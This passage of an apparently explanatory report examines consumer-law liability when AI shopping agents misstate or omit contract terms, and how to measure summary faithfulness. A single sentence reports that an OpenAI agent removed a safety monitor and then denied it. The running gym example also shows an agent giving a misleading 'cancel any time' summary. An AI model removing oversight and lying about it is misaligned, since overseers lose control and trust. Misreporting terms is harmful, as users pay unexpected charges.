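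In ELI's view, what the consumer is taken to know depends on where the information came from. Information that the seller must provide should reach the consumer when it reaches the assistant, perhaps with the notification that lets the consumer object. Information that the assistant finds itself should be attributed to the consumer only if the consumer can see it, for example in a log. If the fitness agent had found a review complaining that the company ignores cancellation emails, then under ELI's proposal the company could not argue that the user knew about this unless the agent had made the review available to them.

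The difficult case is when the assistant receives the seller's information but doesn't pass it on to the consumer. ELI notes in a footnote that EU law requires a seller to give information but doesn't require the consumer to read it. ELI also considers it irrelevant to the seller's duty that the assistant processes the information and the consumer never sees it. On that reading, the fitness company has met its duty to inform. But ELI's attribution rule seems to assume a well-designed assistant, one that lets the seller's information reach the assistant and the consumer at the same time. The rule leaves open who should bear the risk if the assistant isn't designed that way.

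Another problem with the standard of availability is that a log of everything the agent opened might run to hundreds of pages, and very few shoppers open even one linked contract. A user could be treated as knowing about the exit charge because it was on page 212 of the log.

If the company had left the joining fee out of its terms, but the agent had found it elsewhere and taken it into account, ELI thinks the consumer might have no claim for compensation, because the omission would not have affected the decision. Authorities could still penalise the company. Denying compensation makes sense if the agent weighed the fee as the user would have, but less sense if it found the fee, ignored it and signed up.

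A consumer who buys a service online in the EU usually has 14 days to withdraw from the contract. If the seller failed to tell the consumer about that right, the period grows by up to 12 months. A user whose agent received the notice could therefore have two weeks or more than a year to withdraw, depending on whether telling the agent counts as telling the user.

### The 2025 model rules

The European Law Institute (ELI) turned its principles into 25 model articles, which its fellows adopted on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules bind nobody unless a legislature enacts them or parties write them into a contract. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises four that are relevant when an agent fails to pass on a disclosure.

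Article 6 requires the supplier of an assistant to include a step where the consumer confirms a contract or can object to it, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. This would have given the fitness user a chance to stop the purchase. Whether the user would have stopped it depends on what the notification included. A notification such as "Fitness membership, $30 a month, object within 10 minutes" would repeat the agent's original omission, and the user in the example did tell the agent to go ahead.

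Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and the supplier's duty to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. The duty to warn resembles the human agent's duty to inform, but it is much narrower, at least as the summary describes it. For example, it may not cover a gym's unpleasant exit charge, because such a charge does not necessarily make the gym a problematic trading partner.

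Under Article 22, an assistant's actions may not count as the consumer's if it behaves in a way that departs from reasonable expectations. This is an important change of emphasis from 2023, when ELI held that even an entirely unanticipated decision remained the consumer's as far as the seller was concerned. Article 22 would probably help a user who had asked for a membership with no minimum term and ended up in a 12-month contract. It is less likely to help the user in the example, because the agent signed up as asked and only the description it gave beforehand departed from the user's expectations. Applying Article 22 to that description would stretch a rule about the assistant's actions to cover its messages, although a reasonable user arguably expects an accurate description too.

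Two speakers at the webinar had reservations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried about fairness to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and thought some of the liability rules might discourage innovation by overburdening suppliers. She also doubted that treating assistants as tools differs much from agency law, since many features of the rules resemble it. Dirk Staudenmayer, an official at the European Commission, praised the added legal certainty but cautioned that some provisions may be too rigid. Twigg-Flesner (2025), in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, recommends the rules as a template for the UK, though he helped write them.

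### Who should bear the loss

Three main parties could bear the cost when an agent fails to pass on a disclosure. The table shows each option for the user who leaves after three payments. That user expected to pay $90 but owes $275 under the terms, so $185 is in dispute.

| Rule | What the company collects | What the user pays in the end | Who bears the $185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to the agent is enough | $275 | $275 | User |
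| The user must actually know of a charge | $90 | $90 | Company |
| Delivery is enough, but the agent provider compensates the user | $275 | $90 | Agent provider |

Sellers have a good case for the rule that delivering a disclosure to the agent is enough. They didn't choose the agent and can't inspect its messages. A rule that depends on what the user knew would invite false claims, because any customer who regretted a purchase could say that the agent hadn't passed the disclosure on. Consumer law has never required sellers to prove that a human customer read the terms, and it would be strange to require that proof only for customers who have an agent to help them read.

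Many disclosure laws have a purpose that delivery to a machine cannot serve, such as making a person pause before paying. For a large or irreversible purchase, it therefore seems reasonable to require that the person actually learn the main terms. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, asks legislators to preserve rights such as access to pre-contractual information, even if contracts made by AI require a different way of delivering it. But a seller who bears the whole risk that an agent fails to pass information on correctly can refuse orders from agents. ELI has suggested limiting such refusals by presuming that terms prohibiting or restricting agents are unfair. Combining that presumption with a rule that puts the whole risk on sellers would force them to accept agents and pay for the agents' mistakes.

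The agent provider is usually in the best position to prevent the loss. It decides how the agent summarises terms, can test thousands of summaries before release, and can spread the cost of the remaining errors over all its users. Participants in ELI's webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders" for similar reasons, and also discussed insurance. The main objection is cost, since a provider that charges nothing, or $20 a month, may not want to guarantee every contract its users enter into. Some providers might withdraw the feature or overwhelm users with warnings.

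Counting delivery to the agent as enough, while placing a duty to the user on the agent's provider, seems the most defensible of the three options. It follows the existing law for human agents, under which the seller can rely on having told the representative and the client can recover losses from a representative who didn't pass the information on. It would still need an exception for sellers that know the agent will miss a term or have arranged for it to do so. A rule under which delivery is enough and nobody owes the user anything is hard to justify, because it keeps agency law's protection for the seller without its protection for the client.

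Even under the combined rule, the user might not recover the full $185, because a court would normally ask what they would have done with accurate information. A user who would have cancelled on day 5 has a good claim, perhaps reduced by the value of three months at the gym, but one who would have joined anyway has lost little or nothing.

All of this also depends on evidence of what the agent received and what it told the user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the lack of reliable answers about whom an agent acted for, with what authority and with what legal effect a "legal attribution gap". It argues that each answer needs evidence that a court or regulator can rely on. If an agent failed to pass on a disclosure, the most useful evidence would be the terms as the agent received them and the message it sent. The provider, which is the company the user would be suing, is likely to hold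 both.

### Claims against the agent provider

Under existing EU law, the natural claim is for breach of the contract to supply the agent. ELI treats an assistant's unanticipated decision as a failure of the product to conform to that contract. It says that a consumer whose assistant gathers erroneous information should seek redress from the assistant's provider, but admits that this may be difficult in practice. The EU directive on digital content lets a consumer demand a repair, a lower price (which doesn't help the user of a free agent) or an end to the contract, but it leaves damages to national law.

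Product liability is unlikely to fill the gap. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but not purely financial losses such as an exit charge. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed it. It says businesses should train their agents not to mislead customers by what they say or leave out. A business that breaks consumer law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

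Most of the guidance concerns sellers that use agents to deal with their customers, for example to process refunds. One example closer to the fitness case is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects accurate results and prominent disclosure of important information, such as how much of the market the agent searched. A company that supplies a shopping agent is also a business dealing with a customer, and the UK's 2024 Act covers a trader's acts and omissions in promoting or supplying another trader's product. One can therefore reasonably argue that the provider itself commits an unfair practice when its agent leaves out the exit charge. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that has no arrangement with the seller, since it is less clear that a neutral summary promotes anything.

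The CMA's accompanying research, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), discusses the risk that an agent will not be a "faithful servant" to the consumer. In a case study, a personal agent manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and finances. The suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, strong audit logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. That last safeguard would not cover the fitness user, whose agent followed its instructions but described the purchase badly. Neither document addresses whether a seller informs a consumer by telling the consumer's agent.

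American law offers a similar route through the ban on deceptive practices. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that a practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, if the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and if the point is material. Most of the article is about discrimination in lending, but it also argues that some false statements by language models plausibly meet this test.

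"You can cancel any time" is a strong candidate for a deceptive statement. It would lead most people to expect no exit charge, and a charge of half the remaining payments is likely to affect their decision. The provider might argue that a reasonable user would have checked, and point to its warning that the agent can make mistakes. Gillis and colleagues doubt that such disclaimers are enough, particularly where the consumer expects authoritative advice. They cite a case against the fuel-card company FleetCor, in which the court held that tiny print did not correct the overall impression its advertisements created. The comparison isn't exact, because warnings in AI products are often short and fairly visible. Still, a provider that advertises an agent as a way to avoid reading terms would have trouble arguing that its users should have read them.

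The missing joining fee is a harder case because Gillis and colleagues discuss false output, and the agent's statement about the monthly price was true. The FTC has long treated a misleading omission as a possible form of deception, so the user could argue that "$30 a month" implied there were no other fees. An agent that said only "I found a gym near you" would have implied much less about the cost.

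A user can't sue under the FTC Act, but almost all state laws against deceptive practices allow private claims. Gillis and colleagues report many exemptions from these state laws, including for insurance companies in twenty-one states and most lenders in seven. For consumer financial products, federal law also bans "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. That ban could cover an agent that recommends a loan and omits a fee, if the agent's provider counts as offering a financial product or service.

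The best-known ruling on an AI system that misdescribed terms involved the seller's own chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page on the airline's website said he could not. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* treats the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents say.

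The ruling helps a user who sues an agent provider, because it shows that a correct statement elsewhere does not necessarily excuse a wrong one. It doesn't help much against the fitness company, which published only correct terms that another business's agent got wrong. Air Canada had published both the correct statement and the false one.

New legislation may settle some of this in the EU. In August 2025, MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reported that Christoph Busch, one of the lawyers behind the ELI rules, had called for the planned Digital Fairness Act to regulate purchasing agents explicitly. The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. The proposal addresses agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness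 Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well in that area. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

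## How an agent should choose what to tell its user

Whoever ends up paying for an omission, the agent has to decide what goes into its message. Suppose the fitness company's full contract runs to 5,000 words. Besides the six items discussed so far, it gives the company's postal address and requires members to take any dispute to an out-of-court complaints service, which charges them $50. Another page on the company's website mentions that the gym's only entrance has steps. An agent could choose from all this in at least four ways:

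- Repeat every item that the law requires the seller to disclose.
- Report what a reasonable or average consumer would find material.
- Report what matters to this particular user.
- Always report a fixed minimum, then tailor the rest to the user.

The table shows what each rule would probably select for a wheelchair user who has told the agent they plan to stay for years.

| Item | Every required item (EU list) | Average consumer | This user | Fixed minimum, then tailoring |
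|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price and joining fee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12-month minimum and exit charge | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Trial-cancellation deadline | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Company's postal address | Yes | Not under the American test, but yes under the EU's | No | No |
| Dispute clause | Yes | Probably not | No | On request |
| Steps at the only entrance | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

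### Repeating every required item

An agent that repeats every required item doesn't have to make judgements about the user, and anyone with the legal list can check whether it did so. But reciting all twenty or so items on the EU list would bring back the information overload that critics of disclosure complain about, and would still leave out the steps.

The rule doesn't work under some American statutes. ROSCA, for example, doesn't list the "material terms", so an agent would have to decide which terms are material before it could repeat them.

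### What an average consumer would find material

American and European law test materiality differently. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a statement or omission is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's conduct or decision about a product. The FTC takes the viewpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and in many cases it presumes materiality from the nature of the practice. All six fitness items would almost certainly be material because each affects what the user pays or how long they must keep paying, but the postal address would not.

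Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision about a purchase. Leaving it out is misleading if doing so is also likely to change that consumer's decision. As under the British Act, information that is hidden, unclear or late counts as left out. When an advertisement gives a product's characteristics and price, certain facts automatically count as material, including the total price and the trader's address. An agent that strictly followed the EU test would therefore report an address that hardly any gym member would consider when deciding.

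The EU's Court of Justice describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In 2024 it accepted that cognitive biases can affect even such a consumer. A court could therefore consider that people who join a gym tend to overestimate how long they will keep going, which makes the exit charge more important to disclose.

Both tests suit a seller that sends one message to thousands of people. They work less well for an agent that writes to one person, because the average consumer can climb steps but the agent's user may not be able to. Under the FTC's statement, if a practice mainly targets a particular group, the agency judges it from that group's perspective. The statement doesn't extend this to a single person, but a provider that knows its user is in a wheelchair would find it hard to argue that the steps were immaterial because most people don't mind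 them.

### Estimating what an item is worth to the user

Economists have a standard way to decide whether a fact is worth knowing, called the value of information. Applied here, the agent should report an item when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the item changes the user's decision, *L* is the loss the user avoids by changing it, and *c* is the cost of the user's attention.

Suppose 10 out of 100 users like the one in the example would join, leave after three payments and pay the $135 exit charge, but would have turned the offer down if they had known about the charge. Reporting the charge is then worth 0.10 × $135 = $13.50 per user. If reporting the dispute clause would change the decision of only one user in 100, and save that person the $50 fee, it is worth 0.01 × $50 = $0.50 per user.

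The cost of the user's attention is harder to estimate. A 25-word sentence takes about six seconds to read at 238 words a minute, which costs about 3.5 cents if the user's time is worth $20 an hour. By this estimate, the agent should also report the dispute clause and many other clauses in the contract.

The larger cost is that each extra sentence makes the others easier to miss. If adding the dispute clause lowers the chance that the user takes in the exit charge by five percentage points, it costs 0.05 × $13.50, or about 68 cents, and the agent should leave it out. At two points, the cost is 27 cents and the agent should keep it. An agent provider could measure this effect by experiment. Without that measurement, the rule is clear about the exit charge but not about minor clauses.

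### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula is least reliable for rare, large losses. Suppose a travel insurance policy excludes emergency evacuation, and one user in 10,000 would have bought different cover and avoided a $50,000 bill if the agent had mentioned it. Reporting the exclusion is then worth $5. But nobody can estimate such a small chance with much confidence. If the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, reporting the exclusion could be worth as little as 50 cents, the same as reporting the dispute clause, or as much as $50, nearly four times the value of reporting the exit charge. Multiplying probability by loss also counts a $50,000 bill as only a thousand times worse than a $50 one, even though the larger bill could bankrupt the user.

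Wrong guesses about the user can be just as damaging. The wheelchair user plans to stay for years, so the agent might put the chance that the exit charge matters at 0.2%. The expected cost of the charge is then only 27 cents, so the agent leaves it out of the message. But people who plan to stay for years sometimes lose their jobs or move to another city. The user can't correct the agent's estimate, because they never see what it left out.

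Some rights can't sensibly be valued in money. If the gym shares members' workout records with advertisers, the user may refuse to join even if they would lose no money. Other rights matter only after the user has signed up. Knowing about the EU's 14-day right to withdraw may not change anyone's decision to join, but a user who has never heard of it is unlikely to use it.

The formula also values each item separately, but some matter only in combination. A user who thinks they can leave whenever they like has little reason to care about the trial deadline, but once they learn about the exit charge, the deadline may be the most useful fact in the contract.

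### Busch's case for tailoring by the buyer's agent

Some lawyers have proposed that sellers or regulators tailor disclosures to each person. Busch, in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, argues that the buyer's agent could do this instead. An agent can process far more information than a person, so overload is less of a problem, and the agent can pick out what is relevant to its user. This is also better for privacy, because a gym, for example, doesn't need to learn that a potential member uses a wheelchair.

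Busch considers two ways the law could respond. Legislators could relax disclosure duties for sales to agents, on the theory that agents can find information elsewhere, for example in reviews. Or they could require sellers to provide more detail, in a structured form meant for machines. He prefers the second because the first would shift risk to consumers. How well informed they were would depend largely on the quality of their agent, which many of them can't judge. He sees EU law already moving toward the second approach. For example, the digital product passport, a detailed electronic record of a product's materials and repair options, becomes mandatory for various product categories between 2026 and 2030.

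Busch's objection to relaxing the duties also applies, with less force, to his own proposal, which deals with the quality of the information an agent receives, although the user depends on what the agent passes on. If the fitness company supplies a complete data feed to two agents, one might report all six items while the other writes "you can cancel any time". The feed makes the exit charge easier for both agents to find and read, but the second agent has still left it out.

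People without agents could also be worse off if detailed feeds replaced pages that a person can read. The European Law Institute's idea of requiring both would avoid that.

The case for tailoring disclosures still holds despite these problems. Hardly anyone reads linked terms now, so even a mediocre agent might leave users better informed about them. But the problems suggest that an agent should pass on a few items even if it judges them irrelevant.

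### A fixed minimum

For a subscription, the fixed minimum might be the date and amount of the first charge, the total cost of the minimum period, the cost of leaving early, and the deadline to avoid paying. An agent that followed this rule could have written: "Free for 7 days. If you don't cancel by the end of day 6, you pay $50 plus $30 a month for 12 months, $410 in all. Leaving early costs half of the remaining payments. The only entrance has steps."

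That message contains all six items, plus one chosen for this user, in 40 words. It is 27 words longer than the original and would take about seven more seconds to read.

A fixed minimum also spares the user from guessing what an omission means. If an agent chooses freely what to report and doesn't mention an exit charge, the user can't tell whether there is none, the agent thought it unimportant or it never looked. If the fixed minimum covers exit charges, the agent must state the charge, say there is none or say it couldn't find out.

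The main drawback is that users who see the same five lines with every purchase will stop reading them. The minimum should therefore depend on the type of purchase. For a pack of batteries, the price and delivery date may be enough. Someone also has to write the lists. The "key pre-contract information" in the UK's subscription rules is a reasonable starting point, but it omits the exit charge. If each provider writes its own list, users still depend on the provider's judgement, although outsiders can inspect the list if it is published.

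A short minimum plus tailoring seems the best of the four rules for purchases that commit the user to future payments. For small one-off purchases, tailoring alone is probably fine.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document whose current edition dates from 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains two others that bear on disclosure. To be honest and transparent, a model must give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts. To support human agency, it should leave people better able to understand their options and decide for themselves.

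*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies more closely to the fitness case. According to the passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or "overlooked consequences", and it can raise these when appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An agent comes close to doing this if it leaves out the exit charge because it expects the user to stay for years.

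The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also limits what a model should infer from past conversations, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded, and it should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, if a user once asked for a two-line summary of a news story, the model should not assume they want contracts summarized in two lines.

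An earlier edition (OpenAI, October 2025) explicitly classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission". It also required the model to be forthright about its actions and their side effects, especially anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". If there was a lot to report, the model was to give the key points first and offer the rest on request. This resembles the average-consumer test with an option to ask for more. The word "deliberately" leaves a gap, because an agent that drops a fee to keep its answer short may not be withholding it deliberately. The duty to be forthright about side effects covers more, since a $135 charge is a side effect of signing someone up. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 edition similar in philosophy and practice to its predecessor.

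Under the October 2025 edition, the honesty rule was a default. An explicit instruction from the user could override it, and so could an instruction from a company that builds its product on the model. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition moves the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the level that nobody could override to the same user level.

The Spec is also a statement of aims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect it. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

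According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec emphasises principles and rules of action. An emphasis on character would presumably leave more to the model's judgement, which could help with unusual contracts but makes it harder to predict which terms the model will tell a user about.

### Timing and wording

When to report each item depends on the decision it affects. Reporting the exit charge is worth $13.50 through the sixth day of the trial, while the user can still avoid it, and nothing after that. The user can also avoid the joining fee until then, but may prefer to hear about it before becoming attached to the gym. The deadline is worth mentioning at sign-up and again on day 5, because the user may have forgotten it by then. Spreading the items out also shortens each message.

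The agent must also decide whether to quote the contract or paraphrase it. Suppose the clause reads, "Members may terminate at any time, subject to payment of 50% of the fees outstanding for the minimum term." An agent could shorten this to "you can cancel any time" and leave out the fee. Quoting the whole clause would prevent that error, but many users wouldn't work out that cancelling after three months would cost them $135. A good message would state the consequence in plain words and dollars, and link to the original clause. The paraphrase should keep amounts, dates, conditions and legally defined terms such as "APR" unchanged.

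### Unclear or unreadable terms

Some contracts are ambiguous. In a gym contract, for example, "half of the remaining payments" might mean the payments left in the first 12 months or, after a renewal, those left in the second year. EU law generally resolves such doubts in the consumer's favour, but that helps only a user willing to argue with the gym. The agent should give both readings with the cost of each, and offer to ask the gym which one it applies.

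The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec contains useful guidance, although OpenAI did not write it with contracts in mind. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should neither guess that it is ibuprofen nor flatly refuse to answer. It should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name.

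An agent that can't open the gym's terms should tell the user it hasn't read them and ask for a copy, or look for another version. If it summarises only the sales page, the user will probably assume that the contract contains nothing worse.

Another instruction in the same edition is to omit inessential details the model is uncertain about. This is sensible for trivia in an encyclopedia answer. But an agent that applied it carelessly to a contract might treat a confusing exit clause as inessential and leave it out, even though a confusing clause about money is a good reason to warn the user.

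### When to stop and ask

Suppose the user had instead given the agent standing permission: "Find me a gym for under $35 a month and sign me up." The $30 price is within the limit, but the user didn't mention a 12-month commitment totaling $410.

Under the October 2025 edition, a model that acts on its own needs a scope that it and the user both understand, covering which goals it may pursue, how much time or money it may spend and when it must pause. In an example about a business trip to London, the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and checks it with the user before booking anything. The edition also lets the model take actions that a request logically requires, once it has told the user, but it requires approval for actions that the request doesn't clearly imply. Here, the request clearly requires paying the first month's fee but doesn't clearly imply the year-long commitment, so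 the agent should ask before agreeing to that commitment.

Permission can also go out of date. The 2026 edition of KIberblick describes an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. By the same logic, an agent that renews a gym membership each year should check with the user before renewing if the company has raised the exit charge since the user last agreed to it.

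Asking the user takes more time and effort than telling them, because the agent has to wait and the user has to reply. If an interruption costs the user $2, the exit charge is worth asking about but the dispute clause isn't. Too many questions would also defeat their purpose, because people who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything, as the October 2025 edition warns. Confirmation screens have the same problem.

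If the user doesn't answer, the agent should prefer an action it can easily reverse. For the gym, it could start the free trial and cancel by the end of day 6 unless the user approves the contract. But missing the deadline by a day could cost the user $245.

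## Measuring whether an agent's summary distorts the terms

An agent can report the right items and still misstate them. Researchers who study automatic summaries test for this by measuring faithfulness, which is how fully the source supports what the summary says. Anyone with the agent's message and the seller's terms can run the same kind of test.

### Scoring a message claim by claim

The tester splits the message into single claims, finds the passages in the source that bear on each one, and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. *InFi-Check* (2026) gives a model much the same steps as an instruction. For every sentence of a summary, the model must list the related sentences in the document, then answer "YES" if they fully support the summary sentence and "NO" otherwise. The score is then:

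faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The fitness agent's message, "Free for 7 days, then $30 a month. You can cancel any time," contains three claims.

| Claim | What the terms provide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first 7 days are free | 7 days free | Supported |
| The subscription then costs $30 a month | $30 a month for at least 12 months | Supported |
| The user can cancel any time | 12-month minimum, with a charge of half the remaining payments for leaving early | Contradicted |

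Two of the three claims hold, so the message scores 67%.

The last verdict depends on finding the right passage. If page 2 of the contract says that members may end their membership at any time, and page 9 sets out the exit charge, a checker that retrieves only page 2 would mark "you can cancel any time" as supported. The checker therefore has to look for passages that undermine a claim as well as passages that support it. It should also search the whole contract, not only the pages the agent opened. Otherwise an agent that read the company's sales page and repeated its slogan would be scored as fully accurate.

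The score also depends on how the tester splits the text. The message has two sentences, so scoring it by sentence gives 50%. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted claims from articles, and the average number of claims per article ranged from 14 to 22 across models. Scores are comparable only if the same method produced them.

A bigger problem is that an average treats all claims alike. If the agent added seven true statements about the gym's opening hours and kept the false sentence, its score would rise to nine out of ten. A stricter rule fails the whole message if any claim lacks support. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence, which scores 0.67 on average and 0 under the strict rule. The strict rule suits contracts better, because one false sentence about leaving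 can cost the user $135. But it would also fail a message whose only mistake was the gym's street number, so a provider might report both the average score and the share of messages that contain a material distortion.

### From word overlap to model judges

Early automatic scores for summaries mostly counted words shared with a reference text. That works badly for contracts, since "you can cancel any time" shares most of its words with a clause that allows cancellation at any time for a fee.

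In 2020 Maynez and colleagues had people mark the unsupported parts of machine-written news summaries, and distinguished two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what the source says, such as "you can cancel any time". An extrinsic one adds something the source doesn't contain, such as a swimming pool that the gym's terms never mention. The gym may have a pool, but a user who joins for it can't point to a term that promises it. Maynez and colleagues also found that entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, correlated better with people's judgements of faithfulness than word overlap did.

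Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022) among the checkers based on entailment. FActScore (2023) checked smaller units, splitting generated biographies into atomic facts and comparing each with outside evidence. MiniCheck (2024) made checking cheaper by training a small model on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. The model matched GPT-4, a much larger model, at the task. Many testers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge.

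### Error rates of current models

Vectara runs a public leaderboard on which models summarise a private set of articles. It then uses a detection model it built to check the summaries for unsupported content (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025). In the late October 2026 results, which Hobbs and Hinson report, the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all of them, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher rate (12.1%) than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0%). A user therefore can't assume that a newer agent summarises more faithfully.

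Longer answers fail more often. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including financial and legal ones, and asked for long answers based only on the document. A single unsupported claim failed the whole answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 70% and 69%. These models are now a year or more old, and newer ones may do better. But the people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that needed arithmetic or expert knowledge, and working out an exit charge needs some of both.

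### How well judges agree with people

Most of these error rates come from automatic judges, which also make mistakes. The standard test for these judges is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The claims come from eleven datasets covering material such as news summaries, meetings and chatbot answers. Judges are ranked by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Random guessing would score 50%.

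The best checkers score about 79.5%. One of them is GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells. It combines the verdicts of three models, accepts 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones. One of the three models, used alone, accepts 89% and catches 67%. All these checkers often miss a single wrong detail in a long summary that is otherwise right, and distorted contract summaries often contain this kind of error. In the set that pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and the model used alone caught 21. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly in details, such as a wrong time or quantity, or two sides swapped.

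Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings of 320 answers, and the judges matched the human verdict on 76% and 72%. People had approved about 79% of the answers, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the human verdict more often than either judge did. But Cheng and colleagues chose their judges on a measure that gives good and bad answers equal weight, and a judge that approved everything would score poorly on it.

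Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who label a whole summary approve it if most of it is right. They had five models judge the summaries in four benchmarks sentence by sentence, then compared the human labels with the average of the sentence verdicts and with a strict rule that rejects a summary if any sentence is unfaithful. The labels matched the average more closely for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The researchers then examined a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences they checked, 61 were unfaithful.

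*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. After people re-examined disputed labels in two summary benchmarks, the measured accuracy of a GPT model and a Gemini model rose to between 90% and 96%. The reviewers looked only at disputed cases, so they would have missed any mistake that the original labels shared with both models.

These results suggest that the best judges are somewhat better than their scores on the standard tests indicate. They also suggest that people checking contract summaries should see one claim at a time, next to the relevant clauses. A reviewer who reads the fitness message as a whole may well approve it because two of its three claims are right. A developer should still correct a reported error rate for the judge's known mistakes.

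### Errors that matter in a contract

Tests of news summaries sort errors into broad types. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) asks judges to look for facts that aren't in the article, wrong names or numbers, wrong relationships between things, and sentences that completely contradict the source. That list has no separate category for a dropped condition, which is perhaps the most serious error in a contract summary. The table lists five types of error that matter more for legal text. The waiver and the right to pause are additions to the invented fitness contract.

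| Error | What the contract says | What the agent says | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | Cancel 24 hours before the trial ends | "Cancel by the end of day 7" | A user who cancels on day 7 and leaves after one payment owes $245 |
| Dropped condition or exception | A member may leave early on paying half of the remaining payments | "You can leave early" | An unexpected $135 after three payments |
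| "May" turned into "will" | The company may waive the exit charge for a member who moves away | "They'll waive the exit charge if you move" | The company refuses, and the user owes $135 |
| Fee attached to the wrong event | $50 joining fee when the trial ends | "There's a $50 fee if you leave" | A user who stays pays $50 they didn't expect |
| Narrow right stated broadly | A member may pause for one month on medical grounds | "You can pause your membership" | A user who travels for three months still pays $90 |

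*Amounts and conditions.* *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on errors in amounts and conditions. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, searched 510 commercial contracts for 41 types of clause, such as a cap on liability. Another model compared each clause they found with the version that legal experts had annotated, checking amounts, dates, exceptions and whether "may" had become "must".

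The models got something wrong in the content of 51% to 57% of the clauses they correctly detected. The error rate was 65% to 74% for amounts and for obligations, and 29% to 35% for dates and durations. Yadav and Gurugubelli explain that a date is usually a single value to copy, while an obligation comes with conditions and exceptions that must all be kept. They also suspect that models fall back on typical figures from their training data, such as a liability cap of $5 million.

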